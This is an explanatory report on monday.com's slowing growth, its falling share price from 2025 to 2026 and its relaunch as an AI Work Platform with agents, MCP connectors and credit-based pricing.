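# Monday.com's July 2026 layoffs and its move to an AI Work Platform

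## What monday.com sells and how it makes money

monday.com is an Israeli software company whose products help teams plan, assign and track their work. It sells software as a service (SaaS), which means that customers rent the software by subscription and use it over the internet. On 22 July 2026 the company announced that it would cut about 620 jobs, roughly a fifth of its staff. It linked the cuts to a change in its main product, from project-management software to what it calls the AI Work Platform, a workspace that people share with AI agents (programs built on a language model that carry out tasks of several steps).

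Roy Mann and Eran Zinman co-founded the company in 2012 as DaPulse Labs. It launched its product in 2014 and took the name monday.com in December 2017. Mann had been a senior technology leader at the website-building company Wix and has run monday.com since its first year. Zinman was chief technology officer until November 2020, when he joined Mann as co-chief executive. In June 2021 the company listed on the Nasdaq exchange in an offering that raised about $630 million. Mann holds a single "founder share", which gives him a veto over certain corporate transactions.

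According to its annual report for 2025, *Form 20-F* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator, monday.com had more than 250,000 paying customers and 3,155 employees at the end of that year, with 1,729 of the employees in Israel and 755 in the Americas. Revenue for the year rose 27% to $1,232.0 million, while the number of employees grew 26%. The company held about $1.5 billion in cash. It rented about 230,000 square feet of offices at its Tel Aviv headquarters and planned to expand that space by half by the end of 2026.

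monday.com counts each web domain with a paid subscription as a customer, so separate units of one large organisation can count as separate customers. No customer brings in more than 1% of revenue, and most customers are outside the technology industry, in fields such as construction, banking and real estate.

### The product

The software is built around boards, which are shared tables that look like spreadsheets. Each row (an "item") stands for a piece of work, and each column holds one kind of information about that work.

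A marketing team preparing for a trade fair might have a board with one row for booking the stand, one for printing the brochures and one for inviting customers. The columns show who owns each task, when it is due and whether it is waiting, in progress or done. Everyone on the team sees the same board, so the manager can check on the brochures without asking the designer.

Automations are rules attached to the board, each with a trigger and an action. When the designer marks the brochures as done, for example, a rule can notify the manager and create a new row for delivering them to the venue, with an owner and a due date already filled in. Users pick rules from a list or build their own without writing code. Forms let people outside the team send in requests, each of which becomes a new row. Dashboards add up figures from several boards, and integrations copy data to and from programs such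 as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce.

A row can just as well stand for a sales lead, a complaint or a software bug, and monday.com has built further products on this fact. Alongside the original, now called monday work management, it sells:

monday.com's products include monday CRM (customer relationship management) for sales teams, monday service for handling support requests, and monday dev for software development teams. Since 2025, monday CRM has had an add-on product for email marketing.

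Work management still brings in most of the revenue. It competes with products such as Asana, Smartsheet and Atlassian's Trello, while the newer products compete with companies such as HubSpot and Freshworks.

### Seats and subscriptions

New users can try the software free for 14 days, then choose a free plan, limited to two users, or one of four paid plans. The price depends on the plan and the number of seats (paid user accounts). Charging by the number of users is called seat-based pricing.

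On monday.com's November 2025 call with analysts, chief revenue officer Casey George described a deal worth more than $1 million with a large European logistics company, which was using 5,000 seats across three products, 1,500 of them for CRM (Refinitiv, *Q3 2025 monday.com Ltd Earnings Call*, 2025). If that is the deal's annual value, the customer pays more than $200 a seat each year.

Revenue from an existing customer grows when the customer adds users, moves to a more expensive plan or buys another product, or when monday.com raises its prices. But a customer that employs fewer people needs fewer seats, even if it finds the software useful, and monday.com lists "decreases in the number of users at our customers" as a risk in its *Form 20-F*. In late 2025 the company began adding a second kind of charge, AI credits, based on how much work the AI features do.

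Customers pay in advance, by the month or the year. Under accounting rules, the company can count that money as revenue only as time passes, so an annual subscription paid in January for $1,200 adds $100 to revenue each month. As a result, if sales collapse in one quarter, most of the drop in revenue appears in later quarters. Of the $1,232.0 million of revenue in 2025, $516.0 million came from commitments that customers had made in earlier periods.

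### The figures that investors watch

Because revenue lags, software companies publish other measures of how the business is doing.

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is the yearly value of the subscriptions in force on a given date. A customer with 50 seats at a hypothetical price of $20 per seat per month has an ARR of 50 × 20 × 12, or $12,000. The measure is optimistic because monday.com assumes that every contract ending in the next 12 months will renew on the same terms, so a customer that has already decided to leave still counts in full until its contract runs out. By November 2025, monday CRM alone had passed $100 million of ARR.

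Net dollar retention (NDR) tracks what a fixed group of customers pays over time:

NDR = ARR today from the customers of a year ago ÷ ARR from the same customers a year ago

The top of the fraction includes extra seats and price rises, minus cancellations and cutbacks. It excludes new customers. At the end of 2025 monday.com's NDR was 110%, so customers who had paid $100 a year earlier were paying $110 on average, counting those who had left as paying nothing. A year before, NDR was 112%, but price increases had pushed it up. This is a weakness of the measure, because it can rise even when customers use the product no more than before. NDR also changes slowly because the published figure is a weighted average of the last four quarters, as Eliran Glazer, the chief financial officer, described it on the November call.

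Guidance is a company's own published forecast of its revenue and profit. On 10 November 2025, monday.com forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $328 million to $330 million. Actual revenue was $333.9 million, according to *monday.com Announces Fourth Quarter and Fiscal Year 2025 Results*, which it published in February 2026. Investors know that companies often forecast cautiously so that they can beat their guidance, so a result slightly above the forecast may not please them. A low forecast for the coming year can also outweigh a good result for the past one.

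monday.com made an operating loss of $1.7 million in 2025 under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the standard US accounting rules. Its non-GAAP operating profit for the same year was $175.3 million, or 14% of revenue. The whole difference is $177.0 million of share-based pay (shares and share options given to staff), which the non-GAAP figure excludes.

Companies justify excluding stock-based compensation by pointing out that it uses no cash, but employees would presumably want higher salaries without the shares, and every new share shrinks the portion of the company that existing shareholders own. Companies also tend to exclude costs they regard as exceptional. In 2024 monday.com excluded a $24.2 million contribution to its own charitable foundation, and companies often exclude severance pay after layoffs. Non-GAAP operating margin, which monday.com uses in its guidance,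 therefore leaves out some real costs.

In 2025, monday.com had net income of $118.7 million despite an operating loss. About half of it was financial income, mostly interest on the company's cash, and the other half was a tax benefit that came almost entirely from a one-time accounting change.

In 2025, monday.com spent about $11 of every $100 of revenue on running the service and supporting customers, $26 on research and development, $12 on administration and $51 on sales and marketing, which left roughly no operating profit under GAAP. monday.com collects most of its revenue in dollars but pays about a quarter of its expenses in Israeli shekels, and the shekel rose 12.5% against the dollar during 2025. The company estimated that exchange rates reduced its non-GAAP margin for the year by about 1.1 percentage points.

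### Two ways of winning customers

The $51 that goes on sales and marketing pays for two quite different operations.

One way monday.com sells its software is through self-service. The owner of a small business searches the web for a way to organise projects, clicks on an advertisement or search result, starts a free trial and later pays by card, without involving a salesperson. This costs little per customer, but it depends on people finding the website. monday.com acknowledged in its *Form 20-F* that its traffic from Google searches had declined, mainly because of AI-generated search results and changes to Google's ranking. Zinman told analysts in November 2025 that Google's advertising channel accounted for less than 10% of new revenue. That is somewhat reassuring, but the figure covers only paid advertisements, not visitors from ordinary search results.

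The other operation relies on sales staff. Account executives pursue new customers, while account managers watch how existing customers use the software and encourage them to add seats and products. Customer success staff help customers set up the software and try to keep them from leaving. About 300 outside partners also sell and install the software. Large customers take longer to decide and ask for more customisation and support.

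The two operations overlap because a large account often begins with one team. George described three deals of more than $1 million each, all with customers that had started three or four years earlier at around $50,000. Results still differ sharply by customer size, as the end-of-2025 figures in *monday.com Announces Fourth Quarter and Fiscal Year 2025 Results* and the annual report show. The customer groups overlap, so a customer paying $600,000 a year counts in every row.

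| Customers | Number | Growth in 2025 | Share of ARR | NDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | over 250,000 | about 2% | 100% | 110% |
| More than 10 users | 63,914 | 8% | 81% | 114% |
| More than $50,000 of ARR | 4,281 | 34% | 41% | 116% |
| More than $100,000 of ARR | 1,756 | 45% | 28% | 116% |
| More than $500,000 of ARR | 87 | 74% | 6% | not given |

About three-quarters of all customers have ten users or fewer, and together they account for only 19% of ARR. Their spending also seems to be shrinking. NDR was 114% for customers with more than ten users and 110% overall, which implies a rate of roughly 95% for the smallest customers. As a group, existing small customers were therefore paying less than a year earlier, and monday.com had to keep finding new ones to keep revenue from this group level.

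At the end of the year, most of monday.com's ARR still came from accounts below $50,000, including many medium-sized customers. Accounts of $50,000 and above made up 41% by the company's own figure, although Zinman had said on the November call that "the majority of the business" rested on them.

During 2025 monday.com moved money from online advertising towards sales to larger customers. Glazer called the effect on revenue a matter of timing, since these deals take longer to close. Salaries and related costs in sales and marketing rose by $79.6 million that year, while spending on online campaigns, branding and events rose by $18.6 million. A sales force is a standing cost, unlike an advertising budget, which a company can cut within weeks, and new salespeople draw salaries for months before their first large contracts arrive. In November 2025 Glazer told analysts that the number of employees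 would grow by closer to 20% in 2026, after about 30% in 2025, according to the Refinitiv transcript.

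## August 2025 to April 2026: growth slows and the share price falls

monday.com was still hiring quickly when its share price began to fall. It published three sets of quarterly results between August 2025 and February 2026, and each time revenue was higher than analysts had forecast. The shares still lost between 12% and 30% on each of those days, mainly because the company's forecasts for the months ahead disappointed investors.

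| Date of results | 11 August 2025 | 10 November 2025 | 9 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in the quarter | $299.0 million | $317 million | $333.9 million |
| Growth on a year earlier | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Guidance for the next quarter | $311–313 million | $328–330 million | $338–340 million |
| Growth at that guidance | 24–25% | 22–23% | about 20% |
| Change in share price at the close | −29.8% | −12.3% | −20.8% |

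Actual growth slowed by about one percentage point a quarter. The growth guidance fell faster, but monday.com beat it in both quarters that can be compared in the table.

### August 2025: fewer visitors from Google

Monday.com's revenue for the second quarter of 2025 was $299.0 million, comfortably above the $293.5 million analysts had expected (Kumaresan, 2025, *Black Monday For Monday.Com Stock*). The midpoint of its third-quarter guidance was slightly below the analysts' average forecast (Globes, *monday.com tanks despite raising guidance*). The shares closed 29.8% lower (CTech, *Monday stock drops despite earnings beat as SaaS era wobbles*).

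A slightly low forecast for one quarter hardly explains a fall of that size by itself. Analysts were also looking at the full-year forecast, which companies usually raise after a good quarter. On the call with management, Raimo Lenschow of Barclays pointed out that revenue had beaten the company's guidance by $6 million, but the annual forecast had risen by only $3 million. In effect, monday.com expected a little less revenue from the second half of the year than it had before.

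Management blamed Google, which now puts an AI-written answer above the links for many searches. Someone who asks how to organise a product launch may read that answer and never visit monday.com's website, so the company loses a possible free trial. Lucid Capital, an investment manager quoted by Globes, directly blamed these answers and said they had also forced monday.com and others to spend more on sponsored advertisements.

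Three executives gave rather different accounts of the problem on the second-quarter earnings call (Refinitiv StreetEvents, *Q2 2025 monday.com Ltd Earnings Call*, 2025). Glazer attributed "some softness" among smaller customers to changes in Google's algorithm, called it temporary and expected a recovery in the second half of the year. Mann argued that monday.com was losing volume more than quality, because people seriously looking for a CRM system still clicked through. Zinman said the effect was almost insignificant so far but was the start of a trend. He added that some of the weakness among small customers was unrelated to Google and that its causes were hard to identify.

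Several analysts asked how much business the company had lost, but management gave no figure. If the effect was almost insignificant, it cannot have been the main reason for the cautious forecast. Zinman also said that the company did not know what Google would do next and wanted to leave a margin for error, which is a more plausible explanation.

The same results raised other concerns. monday CRM had gained fewer customers than usual, which Zinman attributed to the season, pressure at the small end of the market and a deliberate focus on bigger accounts. The company also planned to expand its staff by about 30% in 2025, faster than its revenue was growing. It expected a non-GAAP operating margin of 11% to 12% in the third quarter, down from 15% in the second.

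### November 2025: record profit and a weak forecast

At an investor day on 17 September 2025, monday.com set a target of $1.8 billion in revenue for 2027. It would have to grow by roughly 21% a year to reach that from about $1.23 billion in 2025. The target looked cautious for a company growing by 26% or 27%, as long as growth did not slow much further.

On 10 November, monday.com reported a record non-GAAP operating profit of $47.5 million. But it forecast fourth-quarter growth of 22% to 23%, which CTech called weak, and the shares closed 12.3% lower.

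The forecast was also about $4 million lower than the company's August figures had implied. The middle of August's full-year range, minus first-half revenue and the middle of the third-quarter range, left about $333 million for the fourth quarter. The middle of November's range was $329 million. The company made this cut just after a third quarter that was $5 million better than planned. Brent Thill of Jefferies told management that he could not remember the company ever before failing to raise its forecast for the coming quarter.

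Glazer attributed this to the shift towards larger customers, whose deals take longer to close. Zinman said demand had been choppy during the quarter but new sign-ups had stabilised towards the end. Mann said more visitors were coming from AI chatbots, but he thought it was too early to tell whether they would replace those lost from Google.

Fourth-quarter revenue was $333.9 million, almost exactly what the August figures had implied, so the November forecast proved too cautious. On the November call, Glazer had said he felt "very confident" about the $1.8 billion and was also comfortable with analysts' average forecast for 2026, according to the Refinitiv transcript.

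### February 2026: monday.com withdraws its targets for 2027

Neither assurance lasted three months. On 9 February, monday.com reported fourth-quarter revenue that was again above forecasts, which were for $329.5 million according to CTech. But it expected revenue of $338 million to $340 million for the first quarter of 2026, below the $343 million analysts had expected, according to Globes' *Monday.com plunges again following guidance*. It forecast full-year revenue of $1,452 million to $1,462 million, or growth of 18% to 19%.

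Globes put analysts' average revenue forecast for the year at $1.48 billion, or growth of about 20%, while the trade publication UC Today put the expected growth at 21%. Such averages depend on which analysts a data provider includes, but the company's guidance was below both forecasts. The shares fell 20.8% to $77.63.

On the call, Glazer also said that monday.com would no longer discuss its 2027 targets because of "the evolving nature of the AI landscape" and choppy demand in its self-service ("no-touch") channels (LSEG StreetEvents, *Q4 2025 monday.com Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Separately, the company cited exchange rates as a reason for the lower profit margin it forecast for 2026.

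The new forecast had already made the old target look unlikely. If 2026 revenue reached $1,457 million, the middle of the forecast range, it would have to grow 23.5% in 2027 to reach $1.8 billion. Growth would have to speed up by about five percentage points after slowing for years. Glazer said his confidence in the company's long-term path had not changed since September, which is hard to reconcile with dropping a target he had defended in November.

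Management had also become less optimistic about small customers. In August Glazer had expected a recovery within months, but Mann now said that the company expected choppy demand to persist through 2026. Mann also said that self-service customers had become more expensive to win and expand, and that returns on this spending were below historical levels. Glazer insisted that larger customers were unaffected and that, among small and medium-sized businesses, the trouble was limited to the small ones.

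Arjun Bhatia of the investment bank William Blair asked how growth could drop from 27% to 18% when Glazer expected NDR to stay at 110%. At that NDR, existing customers add about ten percentage points to growth. New customers supply the rest, which was about 17 points in 2025 and is only eight or nine in the forecast for 2026. This calculation is rough, since NDR is based on ARR and revenue lags behind it, but it suggests that monday.com expected new customers to contribute about half as much growth as before. Glazer replied that the guidance assumed no recovery in online advertising or in the number of potential customers finding the product, which is consistent with this estimate.

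Scott Berg of the investment bank Needham asked why margins would not improve, given the company's slower growth. Glazer cited the shekel's exchange rate and the upfront cost of salespeople and AI development. He also lowered planned staff growth for 2026 from the nearly 20% he had given in November to a mid-teens percentage. monday.com still planned to end the year with several hundred more employees than it had at the start.

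### The sell-off in software shares

monday.com published its February results during a wider fall in software shares that the press called the "SaaSpocalypse". Its shares had already lost about a third of their value in 2026. In the week before the results, they fell below $100 for the first time in three years, amid fears that new AI tools would hurt companies that sell software to businesses. Globes reported that investors saw monday.com as one of the companies at risk.

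Investors argued that customers could use AI to build their own tools and stop paying for subscriptions. They also argued that companies using AI agents would need fewer people to do the same work, and so fewer seats.

Seat cuts and software replacement could happen independently. A company might keep using monday.com for years but cut its seats by a third, or it might replace the software while keeping all its staff. Fewer seats would reduce net dollar retention (NDR), while companies that build their own tool instead of ever subscribing would reduce the number of new customers.

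### Can customers build their own?

In February 2026, two reporters with no coding background from the US business channel CNBC tried to build a product like monday.com's using Claude Code. This coding agent from the AI company Anthropic writes a program from a user's description in ordinary language, runs it and corrects mistakes. Before lunch, the reporters had a working tool with boards, tasks, assignments to team members and status tracking, according to UC Today's *monday.com Cuts 20% of Its Workforce* (2026).

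The copy was quick to build partly because programmers had already built many similar task boards. The test is good evidence that the visible part of monday.com's software has become cheap to copy, but a morning's work could not show whether a company could rely on the copy for a year.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, sees monday.com's advantage in its structured data, permissions and typed workflows. Permissions control who can see or change what, so a contractor can update a task without seeing the budget next to it. In a typed workflow, each field accepts only one kind of information, such as a date or one of a few agreed statuses. An automation or AI agent can then act on the status "approved" without interpreting a chat message.

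A home-made tool can have these things too, but someone has to specify them, test them and keep them working. Someone also has to host the tool, back up the data, repair the connection to Gmail or Slack when it breaks, and help colleagues who lose access. For the European logistics company with 5,000 seats, this would mean running a small software department. A team of five needs far less and might find the reporters' version good enough.

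Small customers have the least to gain from replacing monday.com with their own software, so the company's weakness among them doesn't clearly support the investors' view. At $20 a seat, a team of five would save $100 a month, and an hour or two of staff time spent on repairs could cancel the saving. Management blamed the weakness on the cost of reaching small customers, and the results showed no sign of customers leaving in large numbers to run their own software. But a company that builds its own tool before ever trying monday.com doesn't appear in the accounts, so the revenue figures can't be used to tell it apart from a visitor lost to Google's AI answers.

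monday.com had its own stories of customers building software. George told analysts in November about a large European insurer that needed a reporting tool and would normally have bought one for about $150,000. At monday.com's conference it had tried the company's new AI tools, and in 20 minutes, he said, it built something better. He also described a retailer that solved a year-old reporting problem in under half an hour. George offered these cases as evidence of demand for monday.com's platform, and they are, since the customers built their tools on top of it. They also support the investors' claim, because some other software company apparently lost a sale of $150,000 to 20 minutes of work by people who were not professional developers.

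The company replied that customers would want to do this building inside monday.com, where their data, permissions and workflows already were. Ryan MacWilliams of Wells Fargo similarly suggested to Zinman in February that many workflows do not need AI to improvise, and that it can make more sense to add agents to a process that already works every time. Zinman said this was exactly how the company thought about it.

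That is a reasonable argument for customers who already have years of work in the system. It is less persuasive to new customers with no boards to build on, and the February forecast implied that the problem was attracting new customers. Competitors also have structured data. Asana and Atlassian were adding agents to their own products, and Microsoft could bundle agents with software that most offices already had.

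### What if customers need fewer seats?

At a hypothetical price of $20 per seat per month, a customer with 100 seats pays Monday.com $2,000 a month. If AI agents let that customer manage with 70 seats, it pays $1,400, and Monday.com must replace the other $600 with revenue from elsewhere.

monday.com could raise its prices, but the remaining 70 seats would have to cost about $28.57 each, an increase of 43%. It could win new customers to fill the 30 empty seats, at a time when they were becoming more expensive to find. Or it could charge for the agents' work through AI credits. In that case the customer would have to spend $600 a month on credits for monday.com to end up where it started, and possibly more to leave the same profit, since running AI models costs money.

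In early 2026, AI revenue was far too small to fill such a gap. monday vibe, which builds apps from written descriptions, had passed $1 million in annual recurring revenue faster than any of the company's earlier products, but the company's total revenue was running at more than $1.3 billion a year. Glazer had told analysts in November 2025 that he did not expect AI to bring in very meaningful revenue in 2026.

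Monday.com's growth could also slow without any customer cutting back, because much of it depends on customers adding seats as they hire. If a customer that would once have grown from 100 seats to 110 now stays at 100, monday.com loses that growth even if the customer is happy with the product.

Monday.com's sales pitch was close to what investors feared. Zinman told analysts in February that agents would let businesses "scale output without scaling headcount". A customer that does this hires fewer people who need seats. The company was betting that it could charge enough for the extra output to make up for the lost seat sales.

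### The evidence from existing customers

monday.com's best defence was that its existing customers were still spending more each year. If they were cutting seats in large numbers, NDR should have been falling. The figures for June 2025 in the table come from monday.com's release *Second quarter revenue of $299.0 million grew 27% year over year* and from the August call. Those for December come from *monday.com Announces Fourth Quarter and Fiscal Year 2025 Results*.

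| Customers | NDR, June 2025 | NDR, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 111% | 110% |
| More than 10 users | 115% | 114% |
| More than $50,000 of ARR | 116% | 116% |
| More than $100,000 of ARR | 117% | 116% |

NDR fell by one point in three of the four rows and was unchanged in the fourth. The fading effect of price increases could explain declines this small. Glazer gave that reason in August for an earlier drop from 112% to 111%. He also hoped then that large new accounts would raise NDR at the beginning of 2026, but by February he was forecasting no change.

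Customers also committed to more future spending. Remaining performance obligations, which are contracted revenue that monday.com has not yet recorded, rose by 37% in 2025 to $839 million. Longer contracts explain some of this, since they add to the total even if customers do not use the software more. But the part due within 12 months rose by 31%, also faster than revenue. Customers who expected to replace monday.com soon, or to need far fewer seats, would presumably have been more reluctant to commit.

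These figures make it unlikely that AI was already taking many seats away by the end of 2025. They are much weaker evidence about 2026 and later, for three reasons. monday.com's own agents were still in a test version in February. More than 80% of its ARR came from annual or multi-year contracts, so most customers could not easily reduce their seats until renewal. The published NDR is also a four-quarter average, so if the quarterly figure dropped from 110% to 102%, the published figure would at first fall only to about 108%.

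NDR is also an average, so it can stay high while some customers cut back sharply. Customers with a tenth of all ARR could cut their seats by 30%, like the one in the example, and NDR would still be 110% if the remaining customers averaged a little over 114%. That is about the rate monday.com reported for customers with more than ten users.

In February 2026, management could point to customers who had stayed and spent more in 2025, but investors were valuing the company on what those customers might do when their contracts came up for renewal. There was very little data about that yet.

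### The share price from 2021 to April 2026

News reports gave different percentages for the fall in monday.com's shares. Some measured it from the 2021 peak, others from the start of the year or the previous day, and some used intraday prices. Globes reported a 28% fall in August, and CTech's *Monday.com shares plunge despite record profit and strong quarter* reported a 14% fall in November. Neither figure matches the change at the close.

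The table uses closing prices only. They come from Dow Jones' *monday.com on Track for Record Low Close* (2026), Macrotrends' *Monday*, MarketBeat's *monday.com (MNDY) Stock Chart & Stock Price History*, Stock Alarm and Globes. Prices marked "about" are calculated from percentage changes that Dow Jones published.

| Date | Closing price | Change from the 2021 peak |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 2021 (peak) | $444.70 | – |
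| 9 November 2022 | $76.46 | −83% |
| 31 December 2024 | $235.44 | −47% |
| 11 February 2025 | about $328 | −26% |
| 7 August 2025 | $247.40 | −44% |
| 31 December 2025 | $147.56 | −67% |
| 30 January 2026 | about $115 | −74% |
| 6 February 2026 | about $98 | −78% |
| 9 February 2026 | $77.63 | −83% |

Monday.com's shares fell 21% on 9 February 2026. That left them down 47% since New Year, 69% since early August, 76% over a year and 83% from their peak. The price was almost back at its previous record low of November 2022, although the company had since become much larger and more profitable.

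The falls on the three results days, 11 August, 10 November and 9 February, would together have lowered the share price by 51%. The rest of the decline, equal to another 36%, came on days when monday.com published no results, much of it in January and the first week of February 2026. That timing fits a general fear about software better than it fits anything monday.com had announced. The falls on results days are easier to connect to the company's own forecasts, although investors who were already worried about AI probably reacted more strongly to those forecasts.

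monday.com's market value was $12.75 billion just before the August results and roughly $4 billion after those of February. It held about $1.66 billion in cash and securities, so investors were valuing the business itself at some $2.4 billion, or about twice its revenue for 2025. The company had begun to buy back its own shares.

Most analysts who followed monday.com thought its shares were undervalued. Before the February results, 26 rated the shares positively, two were neutral and none recommended selling, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Globes. Their average price target was $203, more than two and a half times the closing price on 9 February. The next day the shares were trading at $75.57, below any previous closing price, and they fell further, reaching a low in April.

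## From project-management software to the AI Work Platform

While its share price was falling, monday.com was rebuilding its main product around AI agents. It first added AI tools to the existing boards. On 6 May 2026, it relaunched the product with its own agents and changed what new customers pay for.

### From AI tools to agents

In May 2025 monday.com set aside four weeks for teams across the company to build AI features. In July it announced monday magic, which sets up boards from a description of the work; monday vibe, which builds small apps; and monday sidekick, an assistant that answers questions and makes changes on request.

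Vibe users describe an app in ordinary language, and the tool writes the code and connects the app to the company's boards. Users can then ask for changes one message at a time. In an example from monday.com's help page *AI Models and Credits*, an HR manager built an app that shows how much leave people have left and who will be away, then added department filters and warnings about clashes. In February 2026, vibe cost an extra $100 a month for up to ten published apps, according to the company's sign-up page, *Start your free trial*.

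Monday.com's early AI features could summarise a text or sort information into categories. Customers tried them but did not make a habit of using them, and went on working much as before. Orly Stern Izhaki, a vice-president of product at monday.com, later called the features "AI dust", according to Todorova's *How monday.com transformed its platform into an agent-first product* (2026), a customer story published by Anthropic.

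At the investor day in September 2025, management expanded its aim to software that does the work as well as tracking it. In March 2026 monday.com opened its platform to AI agents made by other companies, as HRTech Cube's *monday.com Adds AI Agents to Transform How Work Gets Done* describes. Its own agents came out of testing with the May relaunch. In the press release, *monday.com Goes All In on AI*, Zinman called the relaunch "the biggest change in the history of our company".

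### What was new in May 2026

The relaunch was partly a rebrand, since monday work management became the AI Work Platform and several of the tools in it were already on sale. But Zinman told analysts on 11 May that it was "not a feature release or a rebrand", according to LSEG's *Q1 2026 monday.com Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

| Part of the product | Before 6 May 2026 | After 6 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
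| Main product | monday work management | AI Work Platform |
| monday.com's own agents | Test version | On general sale |
| Price for new customers | Seats, with AI tools as extras | Seats plus compulsory AI credits |
| vibe and sidekick | On sale | On sale, with additions |
| Outside assistants | Could already connect | One-click connectors |
| CRM, dev and service | Separate products | Same names, outside the new pricing |

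The connection to outside assistants existed before the relaunch. Mann told analysts on the same call that the few customers who used it were much more likely to stay, and the five days since the relaunch were too short to show this.

monday.com also described the platform as rebuilt "from the ground up". That is hard to judge from outside, because boards, items and automations work as they did before. One measurable change was in the database. Zinman said a board could now hold ten million items instead of 100,000, which is useful if agents are going to read and write far more rows than people do.

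### How a user sets up an agent

An agent reads the row and chooses what to do next, whereas an automation follows a fixed rule. Agents can create and update items, assign owners, change statuses and draft messages.

Suppose an office manager wants an agent to sort incoming customer requests. She opens the agent builder and types what she wants in ordinary language. The builder writes instructions, which she can edit, and suggests boards the agent should be able to read. She gives the agent a name and a job title and clicks "Onboard". The agent goes live immediately, so it makes sense to check its access straight away.

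The manager can give the agent access to a whole workspace or only to certain boards and files, and she decides for each whether the agent can only read it or also change it. She can also connect outside programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. According to monday.com's guide *Build and configure your AI agent*, functions that only look things up work as soon as she connects a program, while functions that send, create, edit or delete stay off until she activates them. She can also set limits, such as letting the agent post in only one Slack channel.

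Finally, she gives the agent one or more jobs, each with its own trigger and instructions. A job might start whenever a new request appears on the board, or every Friday. Colleagues can also give the agent work by assigning it a row or mentioning it in a comment, as they would with a person.

None of this requires code. But monday.com promised in its release that "any team member" could set up an agent, while according to its help page *AI Agents on monday.com*, only account administrators can create and manage agents. If the help page is right, an ordinary employee would have to ask an administrator first.

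### What an agent is allowed to see

An agent can see only what its creator can see, and the creator can restrict its access further. A log records each step of every run. Users can reverse the agent's changes to a board, but they can't take back an email it has already sent.

Sharing an agent weakens these limits. A colleague who uses a shared agent can draw on all the access its owner gave it, including to private boards. For example, if a finance manager shares an agent that reads a salary board, the whole team could ask it about salaries. monday.com lists the private content and asks the owner to confirm before sharing, according to *Run and manage your AI agents*, so the protection depends on the owner reading that list.

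### A support request from start to finish

monday service, the company's product for support teams, has specialised agents that reply to requests. The general agents described above can work in monday service too, but they have no connection to the email addresses, forms and chat windows through which requests arrive. monday.com explains the process in *Get started with monday service AI agents*.

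Suppose an employee opens her company's help portal and asks how many days of leave she can carry over into next year. monday service creates a ticket, which is a row on a board. A program called the Supervisor then compares her question with the list of topics that each agent covers. It uses only these topics, not the documents behind them, so the company has to word the topics carefully. "Vacation requests and leave policies" will match the right questions, but "HR questions" is too vague.

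The leave agent searches the material the HR department has given it, such as a handbook stored in Microsoft's SharePoint. If it finds a strong match, it replies and links to the handbook. HR can also connect a board of leave balances so the agent can consider how many days the employee has left. The log records why the agent gave each answer.

The agent passes the ticket to a person if the search finds nothing relevant, the employee asks for a person, the question falls outside the agent's topics, or two or three attempts to solve the problem fail. HR can add rules in ordinary language, such as sending every request with a certain word in the subject line to a person.

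This design handles questions the agent can't answer well, but it handles wrong answers that look right less well. If the handbook is out of date, the agent will still find a strong match and reply, and the employee may have no reason to object. The software copies changes from SharePoint once a day but from public web pages only once a week, so answers can stay wrong for days after a policy changes.

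Exposing personal data is a more serious risk. The software does not check whether the person asking is allowed to see the text it finds. If HR connects a board that also holds notes about sick leave, those notes could appear in a reply to someone else. monday.com warns customers about this but leaves it to them to keep such boards out.

### Connecting Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini

Customers can also use monday.com through an outside AI assistant. Most of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI programs read data and take actions in other software.

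Users choose monday.com from the assistant's list of connections, sign in and give permission. They can then ask Claude "What's blocking the launch?", and it will search several departments' boards. It can also turn meeting notes into tasks with owners and due dates. *Get started with monday MCP* recommends that users review such changes before confirming them.

In its release, monday.com named connectors for Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot. SiliconANGLE's *Monday.com relaunches as an AI work platform with native agents* (2026) also lists Google's Gemini, and monday.com's developer page *Compatible MCP clients* includes Gemini CLI, a Google tool that programmers run from a command line. Another Copilot connector makes monday.com items appear in Microsoft's search results, though Microsoft says an administrator has to install it.

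An assistant connected through MCP can access exactly what its user can, and there is no shared account with wider access. *Managing AI Connectors and MCP Access* explains that administrators can turn the connection off or limit it to certain workspaces. Apart from those controls, the standard connection to Claude is "all-or-nothing", according to the developer guide *Integrating monday MCP with Claude using a Custom App*. If an employee can delete items, the assistant can too, unless the company builds its own connection with narrower permissions.

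Companies can also connect an agent they built elsewhere. It gets its own identity on the platform, and someone has to grant it access to each board it needs, according to *Connect a custom agent*. This is safer than giving it an employee's full access, but it takes more work.

### The models underneath

monday.com does not rely on a language model of its own for its agents. By default they run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and users can switch to the more capable Claude Opus or to one of OpenAI's GPT models. vibe offers Sonnet, Opus and Google's cheaper Gemini Flash. The company names these families in *AI Models and Credits* without giving version numbers, and it does not name the models behind features where the user has no choice.

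A customer can run the same Claude model for the same job as a monday.com agent and pay monday.com, or connect its own Claude subscription through MCP and pay Anthropic. The MCP connection uses no AI credits, but monday.com limits the number of requests per day.

### Seats plus AI credits

Since 6 May 2026, new customers of the AI Work Platform have had to buy AI credits along with their seats. One credit costs one US cent, according to monday.com's *AI Feature Catalog*. The minimum purchase depends on the plan, as the company sets out in *The pricing model for monday AI portfolio*. These are the prices with annual billing:

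| Plan | Seat, per month | Minimum credits per month | Price of the minimum | Largest listed amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $9 | 1,000 | $10 | 1,000 |
| Standard | $12 | 2,000 | $20 | 8,000 |
| Pro | $19 | 3,000 | $30 | 20,000 |

Enterprise customers negotiate their own price. Customers billed monthly pay more for both seats and credits, with credits at 1.25 cents each, according to Plaky, a competitor. monday.com has offered some new customers a discount equal to the price of the minimum credits, so at first they pay no more than they would for seats alone.

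Each account has one shared pool of credits. Having AI summarise a text or choose a label uses 8 credits, and taking notes on an hour-long meeting uses 120. A simple agent task uses about 10 to 50 credits, and a long one, such as research across many websites, uses 250 or more. Some simple functions, such as writing formulas, use none.

A company with ten employees on the Standard plan might set up what monday.com calls a Customer Request Router, an agent that reads each new request on a board, assigns it to the right team and writes a short note. monday.com estimates that this uses about 5,400 credits a month if the agent runs 15 times a day. The 2,000- and 4,000-credit options would be too small, so the company would buy 8,000.

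| Item | Calculation | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 10 × $12 | $120 |
| AI credits | 8,000 × $0.01 | $80 |
| Total | | $200 |

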